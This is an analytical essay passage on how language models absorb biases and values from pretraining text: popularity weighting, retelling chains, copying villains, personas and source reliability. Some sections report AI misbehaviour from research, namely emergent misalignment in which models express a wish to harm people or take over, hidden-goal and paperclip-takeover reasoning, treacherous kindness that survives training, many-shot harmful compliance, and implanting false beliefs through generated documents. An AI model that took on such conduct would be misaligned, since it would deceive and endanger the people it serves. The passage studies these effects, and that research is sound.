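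Some developers restore part of the signal by weighting texts according to how many copies they had. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 languages, describes an earlier recipe that repeats a text with two to five copies three times, rising in steps to ten times for a text with over 1,000 copies. The *FineWeb2* team thought this favoured the most-copied texts too much. In French, their quality filters removed an above-average share of both the pages with no copies and the pages with the most copies. They therefore gave the highest weights to texts with a moderate number of copies, and models trained on the result did better. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, stores weights that rise with the number of copies but caps them for very large groups.

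Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues at Salesforce warn in *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) that heavy deduplication probably discards useful information. They record how many web crawls contain a page, which shows how long it has lasted, and how many different sites carry it. They can then count a page that one owner has kept up for ten years differently from a page that fifty people have reposted.

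Popularity does seem to carry information about quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models on equal amounts of text chosen in different ways from a web collection. The average score on 22 tasks was 41.7 with one copy each of randomly chosen texts, and 45.8 with one copy each of texts that had at least seven copies in the collection. When the researchers kept all the copies of the popular texts, the score fell to 34.1, so popularity was useful for choosing which texts to include but a poor guide to how often to repeat them. A quality classifier had already filtered the collection, however, so popularity may be less informative on the raw web.

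Deduplication mostly removes repeated wording, so popular ideas still appear more often in the training data than unpopular ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates survive even aggressive deduplication. More importantly, 10,000 people who express the same opinion in their own words write 10,000 different documents, which deduplication leaves in the data.

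### Human preferences in a model's retellings

People also select within texts, keeping some details of a story and dropping others when they retell it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested whether ChatGPT does the same. They used material from five earlier experiments in which people passed information along a chain, as in the game of telephone. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise a story, then to summarise that summary, and so on for three steps. They ran five chains per experiment.

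In all five, ChatGPT kept more of the content that people had favoured:

| Favoured content | Compared with | Example of favoured content | Extra share kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | A wife cooks for a dinner party | 6 |
| Negative | Positive | A traveller sits near a man with a nasty cold | 12 |
| Social | Non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 32 |
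| Threatening | Other negative or neutral | A shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles | 52 |
| Negative, social or contrary to biology | Other content | The hairs of a chin become spiders | 8 |

The material in the last row was the two creation stories Berl and colleagues commissioned. ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. In the original story about the traveller, a man who takes an old woman's bag could be helping her or robbing her.

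Acerbi and Stubbersfield reason that a language model has no evolved tendency to notice threats or gossip, so its preferences must come from text that people with those tendencies wrote and passed on. If so, next-token prediction itself need not be selective to produce these preferences. If people's summaries usually keep details like a sprained ankle and drop the rest, a learner that matches those frequencies will usually do the same. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes from the same result that the preferences people show in laboratories also operate in culture at large.

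The experiments fit this explanation but don't isolate pretraining. ChatGPT had already been post-trained, which might have taught it what belongs in a summary. The largest effect may also reflect good sense, because the material mentioned a friend who wanted to buy the shoes and would want to know about the ankles. Repeating the experiments on a model that hasn't been post-trained would be a better test.

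Nobody seems to have directly replicated Acerbi and Stubbersfield's results, and later studies of retelling have had more mixed results. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* used ratings from 1,068 people and found that the emotions in the stories stayed stable. Its explanation for the difference is that its raters judged whole retellings, including newly invented details, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived.

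In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking it to pass on the important parts of each message to another AI. The starting messages were social media posts about changing jobs, each written to express one emotion. At the end, an AI judge found the original emotion dominant in 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones, but in only 32% of the hopeful ones and 4% of the disgusted ones. Being negative was not enough for an emotion to survive. In another experiment, arguments that people find strong outlasted weak ones when a single text contained both, but most of that advantage disappeared when each argument was passed along its own chain.

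## Predicting a villain and taking after one

If a language model can pick up people's taste for gossip and sprained ankles from their writing, it can presumably pick up the morals of their villains too. The worry comes down to a short argument:

1. People acquire their values largely by copying others.
2. Their copying is selective, which screens out bad demonstrators.
3. Pretraining copies all demonstrators, in proportion to how often their text appears.
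4. So a pretrained model lacks the screen that people have.

The conclusion is about right for a model that has only been pretrained. But all three premises need correcting, and the corrected versions support a weaker conclusion about the assistants that developers make from it.

### Where people's values come from

People get many of their preferences from others. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) report in *Social Learning Strategies* that children prefer to learn new skills from adults but take a disproportionate share of their preferences in toys, clothes and food from other children.

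Some theories of how human cooperation evolved rely on the stronger claim that people copy whatever the majority or prestigious people do, even when this harms them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) questions this claim. If blind copying had led people into harmful behaviour for long enough, more discerning copiers would probably have outcompeted the blind ones. Blind copying might still persist if it served people well in the past and does harm only in modern conditions.

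Some wants don't come from copying. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that human desires come from the brain's own reward system, which makes food feel good to a hungry person and pain feel bad. He thinks most people also find fitting in and following norms intrinsically rewarding. If so, the four-year-old who hears the pirate story already wants food, comfort and friends, and she can judge the captain's way of life by whether it seems likely to provide them. A language model starts pretraining as a set of random numbers, so it has no wants to judge him by at that point.

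### What does the screening

A "bad demonstrator" could be incompetent or wicked, and research on selective copying is mostly about competence. Kendal and colleagues list age, popularity and social dominance among the signs of status that children respond to, and a playground bully may have all three. Better evidence that children take morality into account when choosing whom to copy comes from studies in which they preferred people they had seen receive approval over people who had received disapproval or no reaction. That preference would make children less likely to copy the pirate captain, whom the other characters loathe, but it would not stop them from copying a charming villain whose crew admires him.

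Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, accepts that children copy selectively but denies that this shows they have special machinery for it, because even rats are selective learners. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns little about the tone. Rats are also selective in how they use what they have learned. In other experiments, rats explored a maze without food and gave no sign of learning its layout, but when food appeared at the exit, they ran the maze faster than rats that had never explored it.

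Heyes thinks that similar processes could produce prestige bias. Children find smiles and words of praise rewarding. When a child keeps seeing people direct them at the same woman, the child comes to find her attractive to look at, through ordinary association. The child then pays more attention to what she does and is more likely to copy it. On this account, children follow a rule such as "copy the prestigious" only in the sense that planets follow the laws of motion. They don't need to know the rule the way a cook knows a recipe.

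Chudek and colleagues had argued against a simple attention effect because children tended to copy the woman more on the kind of task that bystanders had watched her do. Heyes replies that general learning processes can also explain this pattern, and cites research with inanimate objects.

Kendal and colleagues answer this line of criticism in two ways. First, they say it misreads the idea of a copying strategy, which describes what a learner's copying achieves and leaves open whether evolution, learning or culture produced it. Second, they argue that some specific explanations in terms of association have failed when researchers tested them:

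- Frog-eating bats learned a new prey cue from other bats more readily if their own cue led to food only half of the time. Critics suggested that an unreliable cue simply made these bats more willing to try the alternative. A control condition without demonstrators ruled that out.
- Two species of stickleback watched one group of fish feeding at a rich patch and another at a poor one. When the researchers later tested the observers alone, only ninespine sticklebacks preferred the rich patch. Critics suggested that the observers had detected the food itself, but the set-up hid it from them, and a later version with watertight chambers gave the same result.

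Kendal and colleagues also cite evidence that one part of the human brain shows activity typical of trial-and-error learning only when a person is watching someone else. They concede that nobody knows whether social learning, apart from language and teaching, relies entirely on the same mechanisms as other learning. *Social learning through associative processes* (2019) presents a plausible middle position, a computational theory in which evolution adjusts what a species notices and finds rewarding, and general learning accounts for the rest of social learning.

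The second premise holds on either view. A girl who avoids the captain because everyone scowls at him has a screen, even if she can't explain it. She may be able to explain it later, as *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* (2022) places this transition between the ages of four and eight. But if Heyes is right, the screen depends on rewards, and its quality on what the learner's surroundings reward.

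Experiments with adults show that rewards can reverse the tendency to copy others. In the first of six experiments in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, 285 people repeatedly chose between coloured squares after seeing what others had chosen. The majority's choice was usually better for some participants, and the minority's was usually better for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new squares equally likely to pay. On the first of these choices, 92% of the people for whom the majority had been right followed it again, compared with 30% of the others. A second experiment showed participants how much others had earned instead of what they had chosen. People for whom others' earnings had been a misleading guide learned to avoid the option with the highest earnings.

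These choices and their rewards were small, but they suggest that people learn to copy whomever they are rewarded for copying. A child in a school where bullies do well might learn to copy them.

### Knowing a villain without copying him

After a few readings, the four-year-old can finish the captain's sentences. She knows he will lie to the girl and go back on his word. She has to predict him to follow the story, and she can do this without becoming more like him.

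Heyes describes a similar result in pigeons. The birds watched another pigeon perform two actions, each for a different reward. The researchers then made one reward less valuable to the observers, who then copied mainly the action that had led to the other reward. They had apparently learned what both actions led to, and they copied the one whose result they still wanted.

Knowing what someone does can even make a person less likely to do the same. Byrnes points out that you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. You learn the same kind of fact in both cases. If a well-meaning guardian had hidden the skateboarder you despise from you, you would have gained neither the knowledge nor the aversion.

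So the human screen may act more on what people adopt than on what they learn. The two overlap, since people also learn less from those they ignore, and Heyes explains prestige mainly by attention. But a person with good judgement may know about many villains without taking after them, so a language model's ability to predict villains doesn't by itself show that it lacks a screen.

### Whether prediction is copying

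The third premise is arithmetically correct, since an ideal predictor matches the villains' share of the text within a given context. It's less clear whether matching how often villains appear amounts to taking after them.

Byrnes thinks that in pretraining, learning to predict someone more or less amounts to learning to act like them. He says that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". The model's prediction of the next token is also its output. A person's brain, by contrast, predicts the coming sounds when they listen to someone talk, and sends commands to their mouth when they talk themselves. There is no simple way to turn those predictions into commands, so a person who imitates someone does it because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire ultimately comes from reward.

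His claim about people may be too strong. Heyes mentions contagious yawning as a kind of copying that involves very little learning, and people don't seem to want to do it. But the contrast seems broadly right for values and habits. In pretraining, the model can't learn what the captain would say without also becoming more likely to say it in the same context.

Later training can change which behaviour a model produces, but Byrnes thinks it mostly selects among patterns already learned in pretraining. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities of a model producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random parameters, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all the later training. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase. Developers have been putting more computing power into the later stages, and Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb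 may stop being true.

Byrnes finds the lack of a screen reassuring, though the numbered argument treats it as a defect. People who are kind in ordinary text are seldom preparing to betray someone, so a model that copies their kindness directly will mostly copy genuine kindness. He is much more worried about an AI that observes people and then acts only on its own rewards. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would have no motive to queue just because others do. Byrnes compares this to the outlook of a callous sociopath. Like people, such an AI could learn what others do without adopting it, but it would lack the social motives that usually make this ability safe in people.

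### A model as an author of characters

A second view is that pretraining teaches a model about characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model to an author, who must understand the thinking of many different people to write their lines. They use the word "persona" for each kind of speaker the model can imitate. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas in 2022, Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and Byrnes himself.

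According to the persona selection model, pretraining gives a language model a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant. If the example pairs a request *x* with an answer *y*, personas likely to answer *x* with *y* gain probability, and the rest lose it.

Suppose the Assistant has a 95% chance of being helpful and a 5% chance of being malicious. A helpful assistant would leave a security hole in 2% of the programs it writes, and a malicious one in 60%. If a training example shows the Assistant writing a program with a hole, the odds that it is malicious become 5 × 60 to 95 × 2, or 300 to 190, a probability of about 61%. Now suppose the user had asked for a hole, perhaps for a class on security, and either persona would have supplied one 90% of the time. The same program is then no evidence about the Assistant's character, and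 the probability that it is malicious stays at 5%. Real training moves in smaller steps and does not calculate these odds explicitly.

Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Other researchers examined a version of GPT-4o that had developed this kind of bad behaviour and found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

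This last finding suggests that a model's knowledge of villains may not stay separate from its conduct. The model seems to use some of the same machinery to predict a villain and to behave like one, so a fairly narrow change in training can lead it from predicting villains to acting like one. But the evidence may make the persona view look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues note that the parts of a model that carry over from pretraining may also be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would find them disproportionately often. They also leave open whether a model could have goals of its own behind the character it plays.

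### What a corpus full of villains would do

Both views imply that villains in the corpus matter, but they differ about which ones matter most.

Byrnes thinks the important question is how much of the good behaviour in the text is sincere. Suppose that pretraining leaves a model with 65% sincere kindness, 5% kindness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and 30% open nastiness or nonsense. Developers then reward kind answers until the last group is gone. The first two groups look identical to whoever gives the rewards, so both grow in proportion, to about 93% and 7%. Post-training therefore wouldn't remove the behaviour of a pirate who keeps his promises until the treasure is on board. Byrnes expects training on tasks with checkable answers to increase the treacherous share, because it rewards success by whatever means.

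On the persona view, it matters more whom the villains resemble. A model that has read stories about ten thousand pirates will write good pirates, but the Assistant is an AI, not a pirate. A model learns this early in post-training, so stories about AIs that turn on their makers bear directly on the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

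They therefore suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text, much as parents might look for good role models for a child. They also see a use for the villains, because if a model represents its own deception the same way it represents deception by characters it has read about, researchers can use those characters to learn what to look for when the model itself deceives.

The insecure-code experiments favour the idea that training selects whole characters, because the change spread far beyond code. But the two views are compatible, and a treacherous character who seems kind would be a problem under either view. Experiments that add or remove villainous text are a more direct test.

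Post-training also leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. A long prompt full of examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests can lead a model to agree to the next one. On the persona view, the examples are overwhelming evidence about which Assistant is speaking.

### Agents that learn when to follow

Artificial learners can acquire something more like the human screen if they have something to gain. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) trained simple agents in a grid containing three identical-looking goal tiles. An agent earned a point for each tile it visited in the right order, which was hidden, and lost 1.5 points for each mistake. Skilled agents moved around the same grid, turning from red to blue as they scored. Ndousse and colleagues call the colour a prestige cue, though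 it reflects success rather than the deference of others.

Agents that learned only from reward made no use of the experts. They all ended up visiting one tile and stopping, just like agents that trained alone. The reason lies in the rule that adjusts the agent:

adjustment = Σ *R*ₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

Here π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, ∇ is the change in parameters that would raise that probability fastest, and *R*ₜ is the reward that follows. If a novice sees an expert open a difficult door but earns no reward itself, every *R*ₜ is zero, so the sum is zero and the novice learns nothing from what it saw.

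Ndousse and colleagues then gave the agents a second task, predicting what they would see next. To do this well, they had to anticipate the expert's moves, whether or not they were earning rewards. In most training runs, these agents outscored the experts. They waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for its mistakes, and only then followed it. They also did well in unfamiliar mazes with new experts, where agents trained purely to imitate did badly. When mistakes carried no penalty, the agents didn't come to rely on the experts.

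These agents learned from prediction what an expert would do and from reward when to copy it. This suggests that selective copying needs reward, although one set of experiments can't rule out alternatives. The experts also had the same goals as the novices, so none of them was a villain. The agents were selective only in their own interest, leaving the burden of exploration to others.

### Five questions about engineered biases

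A model fresh from pretraining lacks the human screen against copying villains, in the sense that no reward has ever made it less likely to act like one. It may still be very good at telling villains from honest people, and may even have learned which sources tend to be truthful. Developers try to make up for the missing screen by changing the corpus and training the model further. Five questions help decide how closely any such engineered bias resembles the human kind.

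- Who applies it? The girl applies her own preferences wherever she goes, whereas a model meets new sources after training without its developers' filter.
- What cue does it use? A cue can be easy to measure and still have little to do with whether someone is worth copying.
- Do outcomes correct it? People in the experiment with coloured squares stopped following the majority when doing so didn't pay. A filter changes only if its developers notice a problem and train again.
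- Do learners differ in it? Some people follow majorities, others follow high earners, and others ignore both, so a bad idea that gets past one neighbour may not get past the next. Every copy of a model has learned from the same selection of text, and several developers may start from the same filtered collection.
- Does it govern what the learner knows or what it adopts? If developers delete every story about a treacherous captain, the model may be less likely to act like one, but it will also be worse at recognising one. The girl who dislikes the captain knows exactly what he is like.

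## How prediction comes to weight some sources above others

Pretraining applies the same rule to every text, but a model doesn't necessarily learn the same amount from each. What it learns from one text depends on what it has already learned from others. If one writer's statements help it predict many other documents and another writer's don't, the first writer may influence the model more than the number of documents they wrote would suggest. The model would then have a transmission bias of its own, one that developers hadn't built into the corpus.

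### Errors that agree with each other

The simplest test uses a corpus with no named sources, in which every problem has one right and one wrong solution. A model that only matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between the two. To test whether models do this, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiments, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains a random error. In another, the errors are coherent, meaning that all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

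The main measure is the aggregate share,

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ))

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to a complete solution, and the sum runs over every wrong solution the error-making program could have written, an average of 12 per problem. The corpus contains the correct solution once, one of the wrong solutions once, and none of the others. A model that reproduced these frequencies would therefore score exactly 50%, however many errors were possible.

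With 86 million parameters, the models scored 59.0% against random errors, which vary from one solution to the next, so they favoured the truth somewhat. Against coherent errors, which are consistent across solutions, they showed no such preference at any size. Scores ranged from 43.5% for the smallest models to 48.8% for the largest in this experiment. They were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

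It is unclear whether smaller models favour the truth over random errors. They scored below 50% on this corpus, but small models also assign probability to solutions that never occurred. In a related test, the smallest models gave about a third of their probability to wrong solutions even after training on only correct ones. On a second corpus with a different design, models with 12 million parameters or more preferred the truth.

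Researchers usually test for a preference for correct solutions by comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one, which makes the preference look much stronger. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible errors. The correct solution then beats any one error by 50% to 5%, although the model has no preference for the truth. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution won 87.4% of these comparisons. That is 37 points above chance, about four times the 9-point margin in the aggregate share.

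Scattered errors still help in practice, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will often be right if the wrong answers split the rest of the probability. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on coherent errors.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the work because of the new measure. One was that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. The main evidence was a jump in pairwise wins from 47% to 79% when the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one. The aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came from splitting the wrong answers. The other two claims were that models do worse than chance against coherent errors, which was an effect of length, and that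 the preference for truth exists at every size.

Whether a model can predict the error does seem to matter. In a further experiment with models of 418 million parameters or more, Krestnikov varied how each problem's wrong solution in the corpus was chosen. In every row of the table except the last, the measure counted the same kind of possible errors, 17 or 18 per problem.

| How the corpus chose the wrong solution | Could the models learn to predict it? | Correct solution's share |
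|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula using every number in the problem | Not at any size tested | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | Yes | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule for all problems | Yes | 49.3–50.7% |

The third row doesn't show that the models adopted the false system. When the measure counted only the wrong solution that the digit picked out, the correct solution still held 65.1% in the 474-million-parameter models. The low share could mean only that these models' arithmetic predictions were less certain. The 86-million-parameter models favored correct solutions, by 55.6% to 44.4%, over those following a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. This is an exception to the pattern for coherent errors, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

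Coherent errors also get the full benefit of being common. When they outnumbered correct solutions three to two, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at four to one, in 90%. Random errors benefited less. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct solution still received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

These are small models working on artificial mathematics, and real falsehoods are seldom so systematic. But a test on Wikipedia paragraphs had a similar result. When the false version of each paragraph replaced names consistently, with "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris", the models chose the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

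### A source's track record

The wrong solutions in those experiments had no author, whereas errors on the web come from particular sites and people, and some sources are wrong far more often than others. A model could in principle learn how often a source has been right and give its next statement more or less weight accordingly.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first reported evidence of this in 2023 (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024). They took the pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained it further in two stages. The first stage included statements that gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "Define xyz Cleopatra", which means that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the people behind the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).

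Each statement began with one of two tags, random six-character strings, in place of the word "Define". Statements with the first tag always agreed with the question documents, and statements with the second never did. For instance, a statement with the second tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. Since the tags had no meaning of their own, the model could learn which was reliable only by comparing documents.

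In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the two tags differently. Still, when they asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. Among Pythia models of different sizes, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters, perhaps because smaller models have learned too little about Socrates to detect the contradictions.

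Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text without anyone designing it to. They suspect that after the first stage, learning a reliable-looking statement also shifts the model's answers to related questions. Measurements of the adjustments made during training fit this idea. Larger batches of training examples should weaken this mechanism, and they did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else.

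The researchers could not explain one result. They included a third tag that the model had never seen before the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with this unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. A person who had learned to trust a good adviser would be unlikely to prefer a stranger. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that models discount sources with a bad record than that they favour sources with a good one.

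Later work suggests that a source's apparent credibility may matter little when there is plenty of consistent text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used such claims when it wrote computer code and made estimates, and it often defended them when another model argued against it. The apparent trustworthiness of the documents' sources made little difference, while how consistently and directly the documents supported the claim mattered more.

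The model's existing knowledge did limit the effect of training on false documents. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, it used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The two studies are compatible, since Slocum and colleagues did not test sources that had built up a record in the model's own training. But if a credible appearance adds so little, models probably don't copy sources for their prestige as people do.

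### Truthful writers as a group

A model may have seen a website's articles on vaccines but none on tax. To use the site's accuracy on vaccines as a guide to its accuracy on tax, the model would have to treat truthful writers as a type. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models do this by forming a truthful persona from features that truthful writers share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts.

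They tested it on Alpaca, an early open assistant, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity as it processed a question could predict with up to about 70% accuracy whether the answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of the other questions it answered truthfully from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automatic judge, even though the two sets of questions were factually unrelated. Training it on untruthful answers lowered that share to 10%.

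Human judges saw a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%. Part of the gain may also come from a pattern in the questions, since many contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

An experiment with invented arithmetic provides stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues gave each of four operators a true and a false meaning, so one operator might have addition as its true meaning and subtraction as its false one. They then trained small models on sums by seven "agents". Two agents were mostly right about all four operators, and a third was mostly wrong about all of them. In the training data, the other four agents used only three of the operators. If one of these agents had been right about those three, the models predicted that it would be right about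 the fourth.

This worked only because the truthful agents resembled each other. In a second version, the first three agents were each right about a different pair of operators. The models predicted that the most truthful of the other agents would get the fourth operator wrong, because the agent it most resembled had got it wrong. A model can generalise from a source's record only by using patterns in its training corpus. If the people who are right about vaccines and the people who are right about tax have nothing else in common, the model has no basis for grouping them.

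Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a model can learn to tell true statements from false ones without a shared style to go on, as long as true statements appear with other true ones and false with false. They trained small models on pairs of statements in which either both gave the correct fact about their subject or both gave facts drawn at random.

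The gain from telling the two kinds of pair apart is easy to calculate. Suppose that half of the pairs are truthful. A model that ignores the first statement has to hedge on the second, giving the correct fact a probability of about 50%. If it uses the first statement to work out which kind of pair it is reading, it can give the correct fact nearly 100% in a truthful pair and spread its probability over all the facts in an untruthful one. Either way, it doubles the probability of what comes next, which saves one bit per pair. In general, with a fraction ρ of truthful pairs and many possible facts, the saving is

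−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

If 99% of pairs are truthful, this comes to only 0.08 bits. Models still learned the distinction at that level. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and began to separate true from false after about 7,500.

A larger model behaves as this account predicts. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual statement, Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true sentences. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, events that annotators had marked as certainly not having happened appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen, so this is little evidence that lies cluster.

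"Truth" also has a special meaning in these models. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the true fact about a subject is the one that the training data gives most often. A model that divides sources into truthful and untruthful in this way is sorting them by whether they agree with the majority. If the majority were wrong about something, the model would class a lone writer who had it right as untruthful.

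### Labels and limited room

Weighting sources matters more if a model has limited capacity to store their content. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. A model could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

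They then mixed in junk, so that only an eighth of the text was about the people they would test the models on. The rest was about others from a pool of 100 million, so large that a given person might never come up. The models could learn almost nothing about them, but when each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20. Raising the number of appearances tenfold, to 1,000, almost repaired the loss. When the junk instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm.

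Adding a label was a much easier remedy. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. They gave the model no explanation of the token. They suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by putting a web page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of its text, and that models would learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

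The token in this experiment marked text whose facts would come up again, regardless of whether they were true. All of the facts were invented.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested domain names on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. On ten standard tests, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well as one trained on 50% more text without the names. Starting the prompt with a web address also changed the finished model's score on common-sense questions. It scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

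When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a meaningless code, the model did just as well, so the benefit didn't depend on the names working as a kind of prestige cue. The codes showed only which documents came from the same source. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and prioritise them, as Allen-Zhu and Li suppose, or the grouping may help it organise the training text regardless of quality. Labels for a document's topic worked about as well as labels for its source, which fits the second explanation a little better, though some topics may also be more useful than others.

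Follow-up studies have disagreed about which labels help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Broad labels for quality or topic brought no clear benefit. Even the addresses helped only when the test prompts were long, with five worked examples before each question. The team could not reproduce the benefit of removing the labels near the end of training, possibly because they used different training text and tests.

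Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the disagreement to how detailed the labels were. A three-level quality score did not speed up training, but a version at least ten times finer sped it up about as much as addresses did. Detailed topic labels also helped. Using addresses and fine scores together brought no lasting gain over using either alone.

They also put the label after the document, so that the model had to predict it. Detailed topic labels sped up training about as much there as at the front. A label at the end comes too late to affect how much weight the model gives the text it has just read, so this gain, at least, must come from better organisation. The evidence that labels help models weight some sources above others therefore comes mostly from the invented biographies.

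Developers can use labels without settling the question. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes starting every training example with a readable label that gives the example's content type, language, subject area and source.

### What the weighting rewards

Training a model to predict text leads it to give more weight to sources whose statements help predict other text. These sources are often accurate, because many people write about the same world and their true statements agree, while their mistakes tend to differ. But training responds to the agreement, not to accuracy itself. In the experiment with aliases, the model came to favour the reliable tag because the statements marked with it matched the question documents. If those documents had contained one consistent set of lies, the model would have favoured the tag that matched the lies.

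Suppose two almanacs disagree about the best week to plant. The first is right, and ten farmers' diaries in the corpus follow it, but ninety newspaper columns repeat the second's wrong advice. A model learns to expect the second almanac's week simply because it appears more often. If the results with tags carry over to real sources, the model will also learn more from the second almanac's next edition than from the first's, including its advice on matters the columns have never mentioned.

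A source's good record can outweigh contrary evidence. In one variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each tag a correct guide only 95% of the time. When the question documents contradicted statements with the reliable tag and supported statements with the unreliable tag, the model absorbed the contradicted statements more. A source that is right about ordinary things could use this to pass off an occasional lie. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might appear well enough supported to mislead a model, whether or not anyone intends it.

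People can be misled in the same way, as when they keep deferring to a farmer who is no longer successful. But a farmer who follows a bad almanac and plants in the wrong week has an empty barn in autumn. She may blame the weather the first year, but by the third she will probably try another almanac, even if everyone she reads still recommends the old one.

During pretraining, a model learns about harvests only from text. If hundreds of farmers had written about the crops they lost by following the second almanac, its advice would be a poor guide to their reports, and the model could learn to discount it. So prediction provides a check on liars, but only where someone has recorded the consequences and the developers' filters have kept the record. People also depend on written records for things they can't try themselves, such as events in a distant country, but they can check matters within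 their reach directly. Post-training on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, gives a model something closer to this direct feedback.

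## Quality classifiers compared with prestige bias

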